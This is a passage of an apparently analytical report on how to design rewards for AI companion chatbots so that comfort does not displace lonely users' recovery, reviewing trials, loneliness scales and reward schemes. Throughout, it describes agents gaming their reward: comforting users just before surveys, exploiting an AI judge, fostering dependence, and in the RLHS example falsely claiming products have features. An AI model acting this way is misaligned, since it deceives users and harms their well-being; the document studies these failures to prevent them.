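When heavy users of a companion are lonelier than light users, loneliness may be causing the heavy use. This reverse causation can create a strong pattern even if chatting is harmless. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 20 are lonely. Half of the lonely users and a tenth of the others chat for over half an hour a day. That makes 18 heavy users, of whom 10 (56%) are lonely, and 82 light users, of whom 10 (12%) are lonely. A survey would find loneliness more than four times as common among heavy users, although chatting has no effect on anyone in this example.

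The conflict between the two kinds of reward depends on lonely people chatting for longer, and there is some evidence that they do. De Freitas and colleagues examined about 3,200 conversations from two days on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Conversations that mentioned loneliness lasted 33.9 minutes on average, and the rest lasted 17.9. But a conversation counted as lonely if a single message mentioned loneliness, and a longer conversation has more chances to include one. Some of the difference would therefore appear even if lonely and contented people chatted for equally long.

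Fang and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial, which accounts for people who arrived lonely and therefore chatted more. But the adjustment misses changes in loneliness during the trial. Suppose someone's partner leaves in the second week, and she grows lonelier and spends more time with the chatbot for company. She then counts in the analysis as evidence that heavy use goes with harm.

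The Character.AI study, which followed people for a year, has the same difficulty. Once the researchers had accounted for earlier well-being and later engagement, engagement at the first survey did not directly predict well-being at the second. Well-being at the second survey was linked to engagement at that time. As a sensitivity check, the researchers estimated people's use at points between the surveys, and the association was weaker at points closer to the first survey. If a year of use had caused slow damage, earlier engagement should have predicted later well-being more clearly. People turning to companions when they feel bad would explain the pattern at least as well as slow damage, though a harm that acts quickly could also explain it.

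Loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. A woman could chat more because she is lonely, find her friends less satisfying as a result, and become lonelier still. In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues, the researchers decided who got which chatbot, so reverse causation cannot explain the differences between groups, which are real but mostly small.

### How loneliness itself changes

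In the simulations, a comfort action harms the user by leaving her situation unchanged or making it worse. Whether it harms real people depends partly on what their loneliness would have led them to do without it. Temporary loneliness can drive people to seek company, while chronic loneliness tends to make them withdraw.

Comfort could do quite different amounts of harm at these two stages. A newly lonely person still has the drive to reconnect, and a chatbot that soothes her might weaken it when she would otherwise have called someone. Someone who has been lonely for years may have little of that drive left, so an hour's calm may do him no harm. If so, comfort could do the most harm to the user who looks healthiest. In the simulations, by contrast, each comfort action does more harm the more of them the user has already had.

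The isolation experiment with teenagers supports the first half of this idea, since virtual contact blunted the drive that a few hours alone had raised. But the teenagers were in contact with people, and unlike a chat with an AI, a chat with a friend can lead to meeting in person.

Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to testing the idea with AI. In another of their experiments, 592 people described a personal problem, discussed it with an affirming or a neutral chatbot, and then imagined raising it with someone close to them. Those who used the affirming chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18). Both effects are small, but they would make a phone call to a friend less likely. However, the researchers asked only about expectations, and in their three-week trial,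 people with the affirming chatbot did not spend less time with others.

The expected effort resembles the wariness of chronic loneliness, but it does not amount to hostility. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the affirming chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more or become less willing to see that person's side. After three weeks, people who used the affirming chatbot felt about as well understood by other people as the neutral group did.

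Loneliness changes slowly in most adults, so a chatbot's effect on it is hard to detect. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, someone who began one point lonelier than another participant was still about 0.88 points lonelier four weeks later. With so little change in a month, a trial includes few recoveries that a chatbot could speed up or prevent. The woman in the new city is a better subject than the average adult because her circumstances have just changed and could soon change again.

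### Does advice to see people help?

The simulations also assume that a connection action works at least some of the time, which requires the user to take the suggestion and then benefit from it. Users seem fairly likely to take it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Of those, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks after the conversation, and 60% had followed advice even on severe, high-stakes personal problems.

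Following the advice did not improve participants' well-being. This result is discouraging for connection actions, but it is far from a direct test of them. Participants had only one conversation, possibly on a topic unrelated to loneliness, and two weeks is too short for most friendships to form. When a researcher asks, people may also overstate how closely they followed advice.

ChatGPT already encourages people to see others. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, an automated classifier found that the text version suggested social activities in about 15% of its messages and mentioned the value of human connection in about 23%. People who used text did no better than people who used the voice version, which made such remarks less often. But the two versions differed in many other ways, so the comparison shows little about the effect of the suggestions. None of these trials randomly assigned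 people to either a chatbot that encourages them to see others or one that only comforts them.

### Who gains and who loses?

Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at leaving it rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without becoming sadder to leave it. The remaining 23% liked it less but became sadder to leave it, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. Random ups and downs would put some people in every category, so the 23% alone is weak evidence, and the difference between randomised groups is better. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the dependent pattern. When the chats were also about personal matters, as they usually are with a companion, it was one more in every 11.

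Fang and colleagues looked for traits that predicted worse outcomes over the month. People who became strongly attached to others, or who avoided their own emotions, tended to be lonelier at the end. People who had used companion apps before were more dependent on ChatGPT at the end. These were exploratory analyses of many traits, and without a chatbot-free group we cannot tell people whom chatbots harm from people who would have grown lonelier anyway.

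Minutes of use are a poor guide to who is in trouble. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, list seven types of companion user that an earlier team, also led by a researcher named Liu, had identified from people's usage, loneliness and problematic use:

- Disengaged Light
- Well-Adjusted Moderate
- AI-Wary Light
- Lonely Moderate
- Fulfilled Dependent
- Lonely Light
- Socially Challenged Frequent

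Two of these types use companions moderately, one lonely and the other well adjusted. A reward that penalised heavy use would miss the lonely moderate users. The "fulfilled dependent" users also complicate a well-being reward, because dependence alone would not show that a companion had made them unhappy. The types describe groups of people, and we cannot tell from them whether a companion put anyone in a particular group.

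Sahandi and Banks sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it mostly as a tool to those who felt closely bonded with it. The closer the bond, the more people said that the relationship gave them a sense of care and belonging. Loneliness differed only weakly between the groups. An AI companion may therefore meet someone's need for closeness during conversations but leave them about as lonely in the rest of their life. However, the data come from a single point in time, and some of the most closely bonded users may have been lonelier before they started.

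### How the assumptions hold up

| Assumption in the simulations | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort eases loneliness at once | Supported | Randomised comparisons after 15-minute chats |
| The relief has gone by the next day | Supported for one week | Similar loneliness before chats and without a companion |
| Lonelier people chat for longer | Mixed | Cleverbot logs fit, but long chats have more chances to mention loneliness |
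| Repeated comfort does lasting harm | Mixed | Attachment grew over four weeks, but loneliness did not |
| AI use displaces people | Mixed | Giving up AI increased contact, but an affirming chatbot did not reduce it |
| Comfort weakens the drive to seek company | Mixed | People felt they had talked enough, but saw others as often |
| Suggesting company makes people less lonely later | Untested | No trial compared such suggestions with comfort alone |
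| Months of comfort harm chronically lonely people | Untested | No long trial recruited them |

For the choice of reward, the most important gap in these trials is that they did not test connection actions. In the five-day model, connection is the better choice even without accumulated harm, but only because it brings progress. If suggestions to see people had no effect, withholding comfort would be justified only if comfort itself did harm. Anyone who wants a well-being reward to favour connection is therefore relying on an untested effect.

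## How can well-being be measured well enough to train on?

A developer doesn't need to know in advance whether suggesting that users spend time with other people helps them. If the reward reflected how users fare, the agent would learn to drop suggestions that achieved nothing. But a reward needs better measurements than a survey does, because the agent will find any way of improving its score. *Against Proxy* mentions that economists call this problem Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

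| Signal | What it captures | When it arrives | How an agent could improve it without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness questionnaire | How often the user feels lonely or left out | Every few weeks | Persuade her that she needs fewer people |
| Brief repeated surveys | Loneliness or mood at that moment | Daily or more often | Comfort her just before each survey |
| Delayed question about regret | Her own judgement of the time she spent | Days or weeks later | Remind her of the best chats and run down the alternatives |
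| Contact with other people | How much company she has | Daily or weekly | Press her into company she doesn't enjoy |
| Signs of emotion in face, voice or text | Mood during the chat | Within seconds | Make her laugh and avoid painful subjects |
| Language model as judge | Whether a reply looks good for her | At once | Use phrases that the judge scores highly |

### Loneliness questionnaires

The UCLA Loneliness Scale is one of the most common loneliness questionnaires. *Beyond contextual stressors*, a study of prison officers, describes its third version. People answer 20 questions, such as "How often do you feel alone?", on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (always). Nine questions are scored in reverse, and totals run from 20 to 80.

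The short form, the Three-Item Loneliness Scale, asks how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. Answers of "hardly ever or never", "some of the time" and "often" score 1, 2 and 3, so totals run from 3 to 9. These scores correlate at 0.82 with those of the 20-item scale, according to *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults*. *Measuring loneliness* (2018), from the UK's Office for National Statistics, recommends asking these three questions first and then, "How often do you feel lonely?" The indirect questions help because some people, perhaps older men especially, are reluctant to call themselves lonely. The Health Foundation's *The missing lonely* reports that, in UK household data, the direct question identified 9% of people as lonely and the indirect ones 13%.

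Researchers disagree about what total score counts as lonely. *Clinical relevance of loneliness in the treatment of depression* notes that the usual thresholds are above 4 and above 6, so a person who scores 5 counts as lonely in some studies but not in others. A threshold would also make a poor reward, because an agent rewarded for getting users below it would gain most from those just above it and could neglect the loneliest.

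These scales work better for populations than for individuals, and the ONS warns against using its questions to diagnose anyone. *Research on the measurement of loneliness* (2025), a report by the consultancy Alma Economics for the UK government, found 50 studies that had used loneliness scales to track change, but no evidence on which scale detects change best. Organisations that run loneliness programmes worried that the short questions would miss changes and that a participant's mood or a life event could sway the answers. Longer scales should detect change better, but people tire of them.

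The questionnaire can show which of two agents does more good across many users, but it is a poor way to tell whether an agent is helping a particular user. *Beyond contextual stressors* cites a correlation of 0.73 between the same people's scores on the 20-item scale on two occasions. If we assume a plausible standard deviation of 10 points for scores, the change in one person's score has a standard deviation of 10 × √(2 × 0.27), or about 7.3. One user's score would therefore have to move by more than 14 points to be distinguishable from ordinary variation. With 100 users in each of two groups, a difference of about 2 points between the groups' average changes would be enough.

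### When to ask

A survey's timing can determine which action gets credit for an improvement. On the first evening of the five-day model, a survey straight after the chat shows a 2-point drop from comfort and no change from connection. A survey the next morning shows a 0.8-point drop from connection and a 0.3-point rise from comfort. An agent rewarded on the morning score would choose connection even if it looked no further ahead than that score.

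The timing of measurement also matters in practice. In the week-long trial by De Freitas and colleagues, the relief from loneliness wore off between chats, so a developer who surveyed users only after chats would have recorded a success every day.

Measuring loneliness in the morning captures only effects that appear by then. If comfort does no lasting harm and connection takes two weeks to work, morning loneliness in the model is 6.2 after either action.

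Brief surveys repeated over weeks would catch some of the slower effects, but they can change what they measure. De Freitas and colleagues suspected that their daily check-ins did this. If the agent can predict when a survey will arrive, it can learn to send a comforting message just before it. The company should therefore send surveys at random times, through a channel that the agent neither controls nor sees.

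### Regret, contact and visible emotion

Asking a user whether she regrets her use captures her own judgment of it, which time spent and mood ratings do not. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) distinguish first-order agency, doing what one wants now, from second-order agency, acting on what one wants to want. Their example is giving a cigarette to someone who craves it but also wants to quit. Asking a user a month later whether she wishes she had chatted less comes closer to measuring the second kind. But she never experienced that month with less chatting, so she may not know what she missed.

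Counting contact with other people avoids some of the trouble with self-report, but how much company someone has doesn't always match how lonely they are. A contact count would not have shown the lower satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found among people with an affirming chatbot. Asking users whether they want to see the same person again would give some indication of the quality of the contact, but it would add another question.

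Emotion recognition gives the fastest signal. In *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, Kingsford (2022) proposed a reward that scores people's faces and voices in real time. On people who were not in the training data, the face model identified the right emotion 69% of the time and the voice models about a third of the time. The combined reward correlated with human judgements of 437 short YouTube clips at 0.49, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variation in those judgements. It often mistook excitement for fear or anger.

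Recognition has surely improved since 2022, but even a perfect reading of her face would measure only her mood during the chat. Kingsford also warns that people react differently when they know someone is watching them, and a company could hardly film its users without telling them.

### A language model as judge

The ONS advises researchers to accept survey answers about loneliness only from the person concerned. Using a language model to score how a user is doing replaces her own answer with an estimate, usually based on the conversation alone. Developers still use these scores because they are inexpensive and available immediately.

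Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots*, tested whether an AI judge could recognise parasocial relationships, which are one-sided attachments to a character or chatbot. Claude wrote 30 conversations, of which ten were parasocial, ten were sycophantic but not parasocial, and ten were neither. Claude Opus 4.1 then judged each conversation five times after every message. When all five votes were required, the judge flagged every parasocial conversation and no others. When a simple majority was enough, it also flagged six of the sycophantic ones. Catching all ten parasocial conversations is limited evidence of accuracy, because a judge that misses a quarter of cases would still catch all ten about once in 18 attempts, and real conversations are messier than ones written to fit a category.

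In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) examined a more gradual process, in which the user says something slightly too affectionate, the chatbot accepts it, and the user goes a little further next time. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, including Ray, a recently widowed retired engineer who begins with small talk. Depending on the condition, the user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, grew attached to it, came to depend on it, did all three, or did none. The researchers ran five conversations for each user and condition with each of eight models that were available for free in April 2026, for a total of 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges.

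Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 separately scored every reply on seven signals, such as whether the chatbot returned affectionate language or accepted a role as a substitute for people. A score of 0 means the reply kept a boundary, 1 that it was neutral, 2 that it mildly reinforced the attachment, and 3 that it actively reinforced it. The table shows the average scores Claude Sonnet 4 gave across all conditions.

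| Model | Treated as a person | Attachment | Dependency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
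| Grok Fast (older) | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When the user escalated in all three ways at once, the overall score rose significantly in every model except the two Claude models. GPT-5.2 ranked the models in almost the same order as the Claude judge, which might favour its own family. Models from the same company scored alike whatever their size, and Singh and colleagues infer that training after the initial stage matters more than size. The highest average score is only about neutral, partly because it includes conversations without escalation. By the twelfth exchange with all three kinds of escalation, the Grok models and Gemini 3 Flash scored above 1.5.

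The two judges disagreed about much else. In 24 planned comparisons of one kind of escalation with none, Claude's scores showed 22 significant differences and GPT-5.2's showed 12. In seven of the comparisons, the judges found effects in opposite directions. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 across all 800 conversations, but within a single model the correlation averaged 0.47 and fell as low as 0.17. A judge can therefore be too erratic for reinforcement learning even if it ranks the eight products well, because reinforcement learning compares one model's replies with each other.

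The scoring rules would also make a poor reward. For the dependency signals, ordinary empathy towards a distressed user scores 1, and keeping a boundary scores 0. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but an agent trained to minimise the score would learn to withhold empathy from people in distress.

CoMPASS measures how a chatbot behaves, but its simulated users could not have shown whether that behaviour helps, because their instructions forbade moments of insight and told them to keep escalating when the chatbot recommended talking to real people. Singh and colleagues think that 12 exchanges probably understate the problem, and in one trial run of 36, the older Grok model called the user "my beloved". A high score may predict attachment better than it predicts loneliness months later, because attachment was the clearer effect of the relationship-seeking chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.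 Testing this would require giving people models with different scores and following them for months.

### Which message deserves the credit?

If an agent sends a user 30 messages a day and she completes a questionnaire every four weeks, a single change in her score is used to reward or punish 840 messages. If every message gets equal credit, useless messages are rewarded for an improvement that another message caused. Differences between users eventually average out these errors, but very slowly.

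The earlier figures for the 20-item scale suggest how slow this learning would be. Suppose one well-timed suggestion lowers a user's score by half a point four weeks later. A trial that randomised only that suggestion would need about 3,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If a whole month of such messages lowered the score by 3 points, about 95 people in each group would be enough. Developers can therefore learn which version of an agent works long before they learn which of its messages worked. Dividing a late score among earlier decisions can speed up learning, as it did for Liu and colleagues' simulated exercise agent, but that agent made only twelve decisions a week.

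*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, describes how the same difficulty separates research on users from the training of models. Diary studies and surveys that follow people for months are hard to run at scale. Many things besides the chatbot also affect participants' lives, so researchers struggle to tie an outcome to anything the model did. The findings usually arrive after the company has trained the model and rarely influence the next training objective. The paper calls for ways to turn such findings into objectives and training data but does not supply one.

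A developer can shorten the wait by rewarding an early measure that predicts the late one. If users who see a friend in their first two weeks are less lonely six months later, the developer could reward the agent at two weeks. But the early measure may stop predicting the late one once the agent is trained on it. For example, contented people may both enjoy their chats and be less lonely in six months, so mood after a chat would predict later loneliness quite well. An agent rewarded for that mood could learn to improve it without making users any less lonely later.

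Past experiments provide a better check on the early measure than observational data from past users. If the developer has randomly assigned people to several versions of the agent, it can check whether the versions that improved the early measure also reduced later loneliness. The developer would have to repeat this check as the agent changes, because a new policy may improve the early measure without reducing loneliness.

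Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, show how a company can pick the wrong long-term measure. As Denton and colleagues recount, platforms first optimised for clicks, views and likes. When these diverged from users' longer-term interests, the platforms turned to "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether people kept using the product. Some platforms have tried asking users about their well-being, but how to optimise for it remains unsolved. Using an early measure chosen because it predicts retention would likewise train a companion to keep people using it.

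### Inferring what a user values

Adorno and colleagues recommend reward inference as another alternative to engagement proxies. The usual method assumes that people choose an option more often the more they value it. In a common version,

P(chat) / P(ring a friend) = exp(V(chat) − V(ring a friend)),

where P is the probability of choosing an option and V is its value to the user. If she chats on nine evenings out of ten and rings a friend on the other, the difference in value is ln 9, or about 2.2. An agent can learn useful things this way without a single survey, such as whether she wants advice or just a listener, and whether she would rather go for a walk than to a party.

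The method fails if chatting has a pull that is separate from its value. Call the pull h, from habit, notifications or messages that end on a question. The evenings then reveal only

V(chat) − V(ring a friend) + h = 2.2.

She may truly prefer chatting by 2.2, or she may prefer ringing a friend by 0.8 but feel a pull of 3.0 towards chatting. More evenings of the same behaviour won't separate the two explanations, so an inference method that leaves out the pull, h, treats a compulsion as a strong preference. Lehman criticised this assumption that behaviour reveals preference. Chu and colleagues found a related limit when inferring the rewards of deployed chatbots, because several rewards could fit the same behaviour.

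An experiment could help separate them. If the company turned off notifications and she then chatted on only three evenings in ten, the sum would fall to ln(3/7), about −0.8, which would suggest that much of the earlier figure was pull. Her own plans would help too, particularly if she said in the morning how she hoped to spend the evening. Choices also depend on what is available. If a woman with nobody to ring chats every night, that shows she prefers chatting to silence, but not how she would compare it with friendship.

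*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes another error. People often rate a situation highly because of what they expect it to lead to, but common methods attach the reward to the situation itself. If the woman values her chats as practice for meeting people, an agent could conclude that chatting is her goal.

### Better off than what?

Loneliness changes without any help from an agent. Many people who move to a new city make friends within a year, and a company that compared their loneliness scores before and after would wrongly credit its chatbot with the improvement. Measuring benefit or harm therefore requires a baseline estimate of how loneliness would have changed without the agent.

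Knox and colleagues define a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off overall than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. In the five-day model, suppose that an evening without the agent only raises her loneliness by 0.2 overnight. On the sixth morning, her loneliness would be 7.0 with no agent, 8.5 after constant comfort and 2.0 after constant connection. Comfort therefore does 1.5 points of harm compared with no agent and 6.5 compared with connection. Without accumulated harm, comfort would also leave her at 7.0, which is no worse than having no agent but still 5 points worse than constant connection.

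Knox and colleagues do not count merely failing to benefit someone as harm, because the same failure might occur in the alternative world. That reason doesn't apply here, since the better-designed agent would have helped her. A company and its critics could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the comforting agent harmed her.

Human company is a third possible baseline. The chatbot tested by De Freitas and colleagues roughly matched a stranger, but a friend is harder to match. Comparing the agent with a friend is fair for the hours it takes from friends, but too harsh for an hour at two in the morning that the user would otherwise have spent awake and alone.

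The well-being people would have had without the agent does not depend on what the agent does. Subtracting this baseline from every policy's score over a fixed period therefore leaves the policies' ranking unchanged in training. The baseline does matter for deciding whether to offer the agent at all, and a reliable estimate of it must come from people randomly assigned to go without the agent.

### Users who leave

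People who stop using a companion usually stop answering its surveys, so the surveys can miss users who left because they became less lonely. Suppose two versions of an agent each have 100 users with a loneliness score of 50. With the first, 30 users make friends, fall to 40 and leave, while the other 70 stay at 50. With the second, everyone keeps using the agent and falls to 49. The average across all the original users is 47 for the first version and 49 for the second, so the first did more good. But among users who still answer surveys, the averages are 50 and 49, which makes the second version look better.

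Departures can also distort what the agent learns. If the reward is minus her loneliness each evening and stops when she leaves, constant connection earns −22 over five days in the model, while driving her away after the first evening earns −6. Changing the reward to 10 minus her loneliness reverses the order, with 28 for constant connection and 4 for driving her away. But every extra evening now adds to the reward, so the agent again has a reason to keep her. Following all users for the same number of weeks, including those who have left, avoids both problems. Some will refuse, and the ones who left angry or in despair may be the hardest to reach.

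Following people after they leave makes privacy a bigger concern. The ONS tells survey organisers to keep answers voluntary, confidential and anonymous, and suspects that people answer less accurately when they lack privacy. If a reward is tied to an individual's messages, her answers can't be anonymous, because the company has to connect them with her conversations. If the agent sees those answers, it also learns when she is loneliest, which is useful both for helping her and for keeping her as a user.

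Comparing whole versions of an agent needs much less data. The company only needs to know which version each person used and how their loneliness changed, and an outside body could collect the answers and return group averages. This method couldn't reward individual messages, but the questionnaires are too noisy for that anyway. Contact records are harder to protect because they include information about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part.

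## Which reward designs keep short-term comfort from displacing recovery?

Questionnaires are too noisy to reward single messages, so developers need another signal for them. Most proposals keep one that arrives quickly, such as engagement or approval, and add something to stop the agent from exploiting it. Researchers have tried such designs on shopping advice, tooth-brushing and simulated content feeds. Those experiments show whether a design is technically workable, and the five-day model gives some idea of how it would affect a lonely user.

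### Engagement minus a penalty for harm

The simplest change is to subtract a penalty from the engagement reward whenever the agent does harm. In *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, Keerthana and Gupta propose a reward of this kind for apps that support people's mental health:

reward = w₁ × engagement + w₂ × emotional fit − w₃ × violation

Emotional fit measures how well an action suits the user's emotional state. Violation is 1 if the action breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the trade-off. A warm chat would probably earn a high reward every evening, since soothing words suit a sad user and break no rule. The harm comes from repetition, so the penalty has to increase as harm accumulates.

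In the five-day model, such a penalty subtracts p from the reward for each unit of harm. An agent that considers one day at a time then scores comfort at 10L − p and connection at 4L, so it comforts whenever L is above p/6. With p at 40, it connects at L = 6 (24 against 20) but comforts at L = 7 (30 against 28). The penalty fails the loneliest users because they talk the longest, and their extra minutes outweigh a fixed deduction. A penalty of 60 would deter comfort at every level below 10, even for users who would benefit from an evening of it.

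An agent that looks further ahead needs a larger penalty, because comfort also lengthens later conversations. Over five days, starting at L = 6, a penalty of 40 has no effect at all. Constant comfort still earns 340 − 200 = 140, against 88 for constant connection. As the penalty rises, the agent's best plan changes from comfort every day to no comfort within a narrow range:

| Penalty per unit of harm | Comfort days in the best five-day plan |
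|---|---|
| Below 46.8 | 5 |
| 46.8 to 47.6 | 4 |
| 47.6 to 49.4 | 3 |
| 49.4 to 52.2 | 2 |
| 52.2 to 56 | 1 |
| Above 56 | 0 |

With a penalty of 51, a woman who starts at 6 gets two comfort days, someone who starts at 5 gets none, and someone who starts at 7 gets all five. Real users differ in many more ways, so a developer is unlikely to find one penalty that suits them all.

### A cap on harm

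A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is tolerable than to put a price on it. A constrained Markov decision process is a reinforcement learning problem with such a limit. Each action has a reward R and a separate cost C, and the agent must

maximise E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …] while keeping E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ d,

where E means the average over everything that might happen and d is the cap. In Keerthana and Gupta's framework, R captures engagement or sticking to a programme, and C captures emotional or ethical harm.

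The Lagrangian method turns the cap back into a penalty and finds its size automatically. The agent maximises reward − λ(cost − d), where λ is the penalty per unit of cost and d is the cap. After each round of training, the algorithm adds η(cost − d) to λ, where η is the step size, so λ rises while the cost is above the cap and falls while it is below. The next table shows this method in the five-day model, with a cap of two comfort days, η = 10 and no discounting, assuming that the agent finds its best plan in every round.

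| Round | Price λ | Comfort days | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | +30 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | +30 |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | −20 |
| 4 | 40 | 5 | +30 |
| 5 | 70 | 0 | −20 |
| 6 | 50 | 2 | 0 |

The method finds a penalty that works, so no one has to guess it. While learning, though, the agent swings between comforting every day and never comforting. These swings don't harm simulated users, but an agent that learned this way during use would subject real people to them. Keerthana and Gupta acknowledge that guaranteeing safety during learning remains difficult.

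If the agent can offer comfort on at most two days in five, its main reward still determines which days it chooses. An engagement agent chooses days one and two, because early comfort leaves the user lonelier and she then talks for longer on every later evening. It gets 196 minutes of conversation, and her evening loneliness sums to 26.6. That is worse than the 24.0 under constant comfort, since she goes without relief on three evenings, but she wakes on the sixth morning with a loneliness of 4.9 instead of 8.5. A well-being agent chooses days four and five, for a sum of 19.1. The cap doesn't change its result, because this was already its best plan.

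The cap also limits only the average across users. Suppose one policy serves two users, who start at 5 and 7, and may comfort them on an average of 2.5 days each. The plan that produces the most minutes gives all five comfort days to the lonelier user. A separate cap for each user would prevent this, but a user could reach it in the middle of a very bad week.

Discounting weakens a cap on comfort over a long relationship, because later days count for less. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, comforting someone every day from day 161 onwards uses only a fifth as much of the cap as doing so from day 1. It would be safer to limit the number of comfort days in the past month, without discounting.

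Keerthana and Gupta propose a conceptual framework and report no experimental results. They sketch a simulation that would compare a constrained agent with, among others, an engagement-only agent and one that has a simple emotional penalty. Ideally, they write, the constrained agent would achieve comparable or higher engagement with far fewer violations. The engagement prediction seems optimistic for companions, because a constraint can't raise the highest achievable engagement, and in the five-day model it lowers that maximum from 340 minutes to 196.

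### A cost for delayed effects

Some agents do not look ahead at all, and their designers can put the future into the reward instead. Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. Twice a day, its agent decides whether to send a message. A message may improve the next brushing, but too many may annoy people or teach them to ignore messages. With noisy data and only 140 decisions per person, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, did not expect an agent to learn these delayed effects reliably. They chose a contextual bandit, a simple algorithm that compares only the immediate rewards of its actions, and gave it the reward

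R = Q − C.

Q is the number of seconds the person brushed, minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. C applies only when the agent sends a message. In the planned version, it had two parts:

- The agent loses 100 if the person has been brushing well, for more than 111 seconds on average, and has had messages at more than about half of recent decision times.
- It loses 100 if the person has had messages at more than about 80% of recent decision times, however well they brush.

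Both averages cover the past week and give more weight to recent days. If a good brusher cleans her teeth for 120 seconds after a message, the agent's reward is 120 if messages have been rare, 20 if they have been fairly frequent, and −80 if they have been almost constant. This penalty roughly estimates how much a message now reduces later rewards, which an agent that planned further ahead would calculate itself.

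Trella and colleagues simulated trials with 72 users to choose the size of the cost. The brushing data behind the simulator came from 13 people who had received no messages, so the researchers had to assume how messages affect brushing and how people tire of them. Agents with no cost term produced the worst brushing in every comparison, both for the average user and for users who brushed poorly. However, the simulated users tired of messages under exactly the conditions that triggered the cost, so the result shows that the cost helps if the designers have guessed those conditions correctly.

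The agent then ran in a real trial from September 2023 to July 2024. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed 72 of the 79 participants, who each took part for 70 days. To check whether the agent's learning was due to chance, they compared it with reruns in a simulator where messages had no benefit in a given situation. The agent had really learned that a message helps in the evening when someone has been brushing poorly, has had few messages and did not open the app the day before. It had also learned that a message does not help in the morning when someone is brushing almost ideally and using the app. What it seemed to learn in a third situation was probably due to chance. Because the trial used one algorithm throughout, we cannot tell from it whether the cost term made a difference.

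A companion could use the same device. In the five-day model, an agent whose reward is minus her loneliness that evening, and which considers only that evening, gains 2 points from comfort, so it comforts her every evening. The developer could subtract a penalty for how much worse off each comfort action will leave her over the rest of the five days. The penalty is 5.0 points on the first evening, then 3.6, 2.3, 1.1 and 0. The short-sighted agent then connects for three evenings and comforts on the last two, which is the best five-day plan. But to set these penalties, the developer has to know how fast comfort does harm and how much connection helps, and the trials of companions have measured neither.

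A threshold like the one in Oralytics is easier to set but works less well here. Suppose the agent loses 3 points for comforting her if it has done so on more than half of the earlier evenings. It will comfort her on days one, three and five, and on the sixth morning her loneliness will be 5.9, almost as high as when she started. The threshold doesn't penalize occasional messages, which is reasonable for brushing, because skipping a message only reduces annoyance that day. But comforting her even once takes up an evening that the agent could have used to help her towards other people.

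Settings can also go out of date. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) uses data from the Oralytics trial to study one such case, in which the agent's information about when people brush their teeth comes to differ from their actual habits. A lonely user's circumstances can change faster than brushing habits do.

### Feedback once the consequences are known

Each of the designs above requires a developer to decide in advance what counts as harm. Another option is to let users judge, but only after they have seen how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) argues that a rating given straight after a conversation depends on the user's forecast of its results. An agent can raise the rating by making that forecast more optimistic, regardless of the actual results.

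The foresight value of a conversation is the benefit a user expects, given what she believes afterward. The hindsight value is the benefit that a separate model of the world predicts from what she goes on to do. The agent's claims can change her beliefs, but they are not an input to the world model's estimate of the facts. An agent rewarded for hindsight value therefore gains nothing by distorting the facts to her, even if the world model is sometimes wrong.

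Waiting for real consequences is slow and can hurt people, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. In their main setting, a chatbot has access to the features of three products and advises a simulated shopper who does not. The shopper decides what to buy and gives feedback only after a language model has assessed whether the purchase meets the shopper's needs. In one example, the shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three has it. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claims that two of them do, while one trained on hindsight feedback says that none does.

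The researchers then tested chatbots trained each way with 200 people, who also shopped for products with hidden features.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
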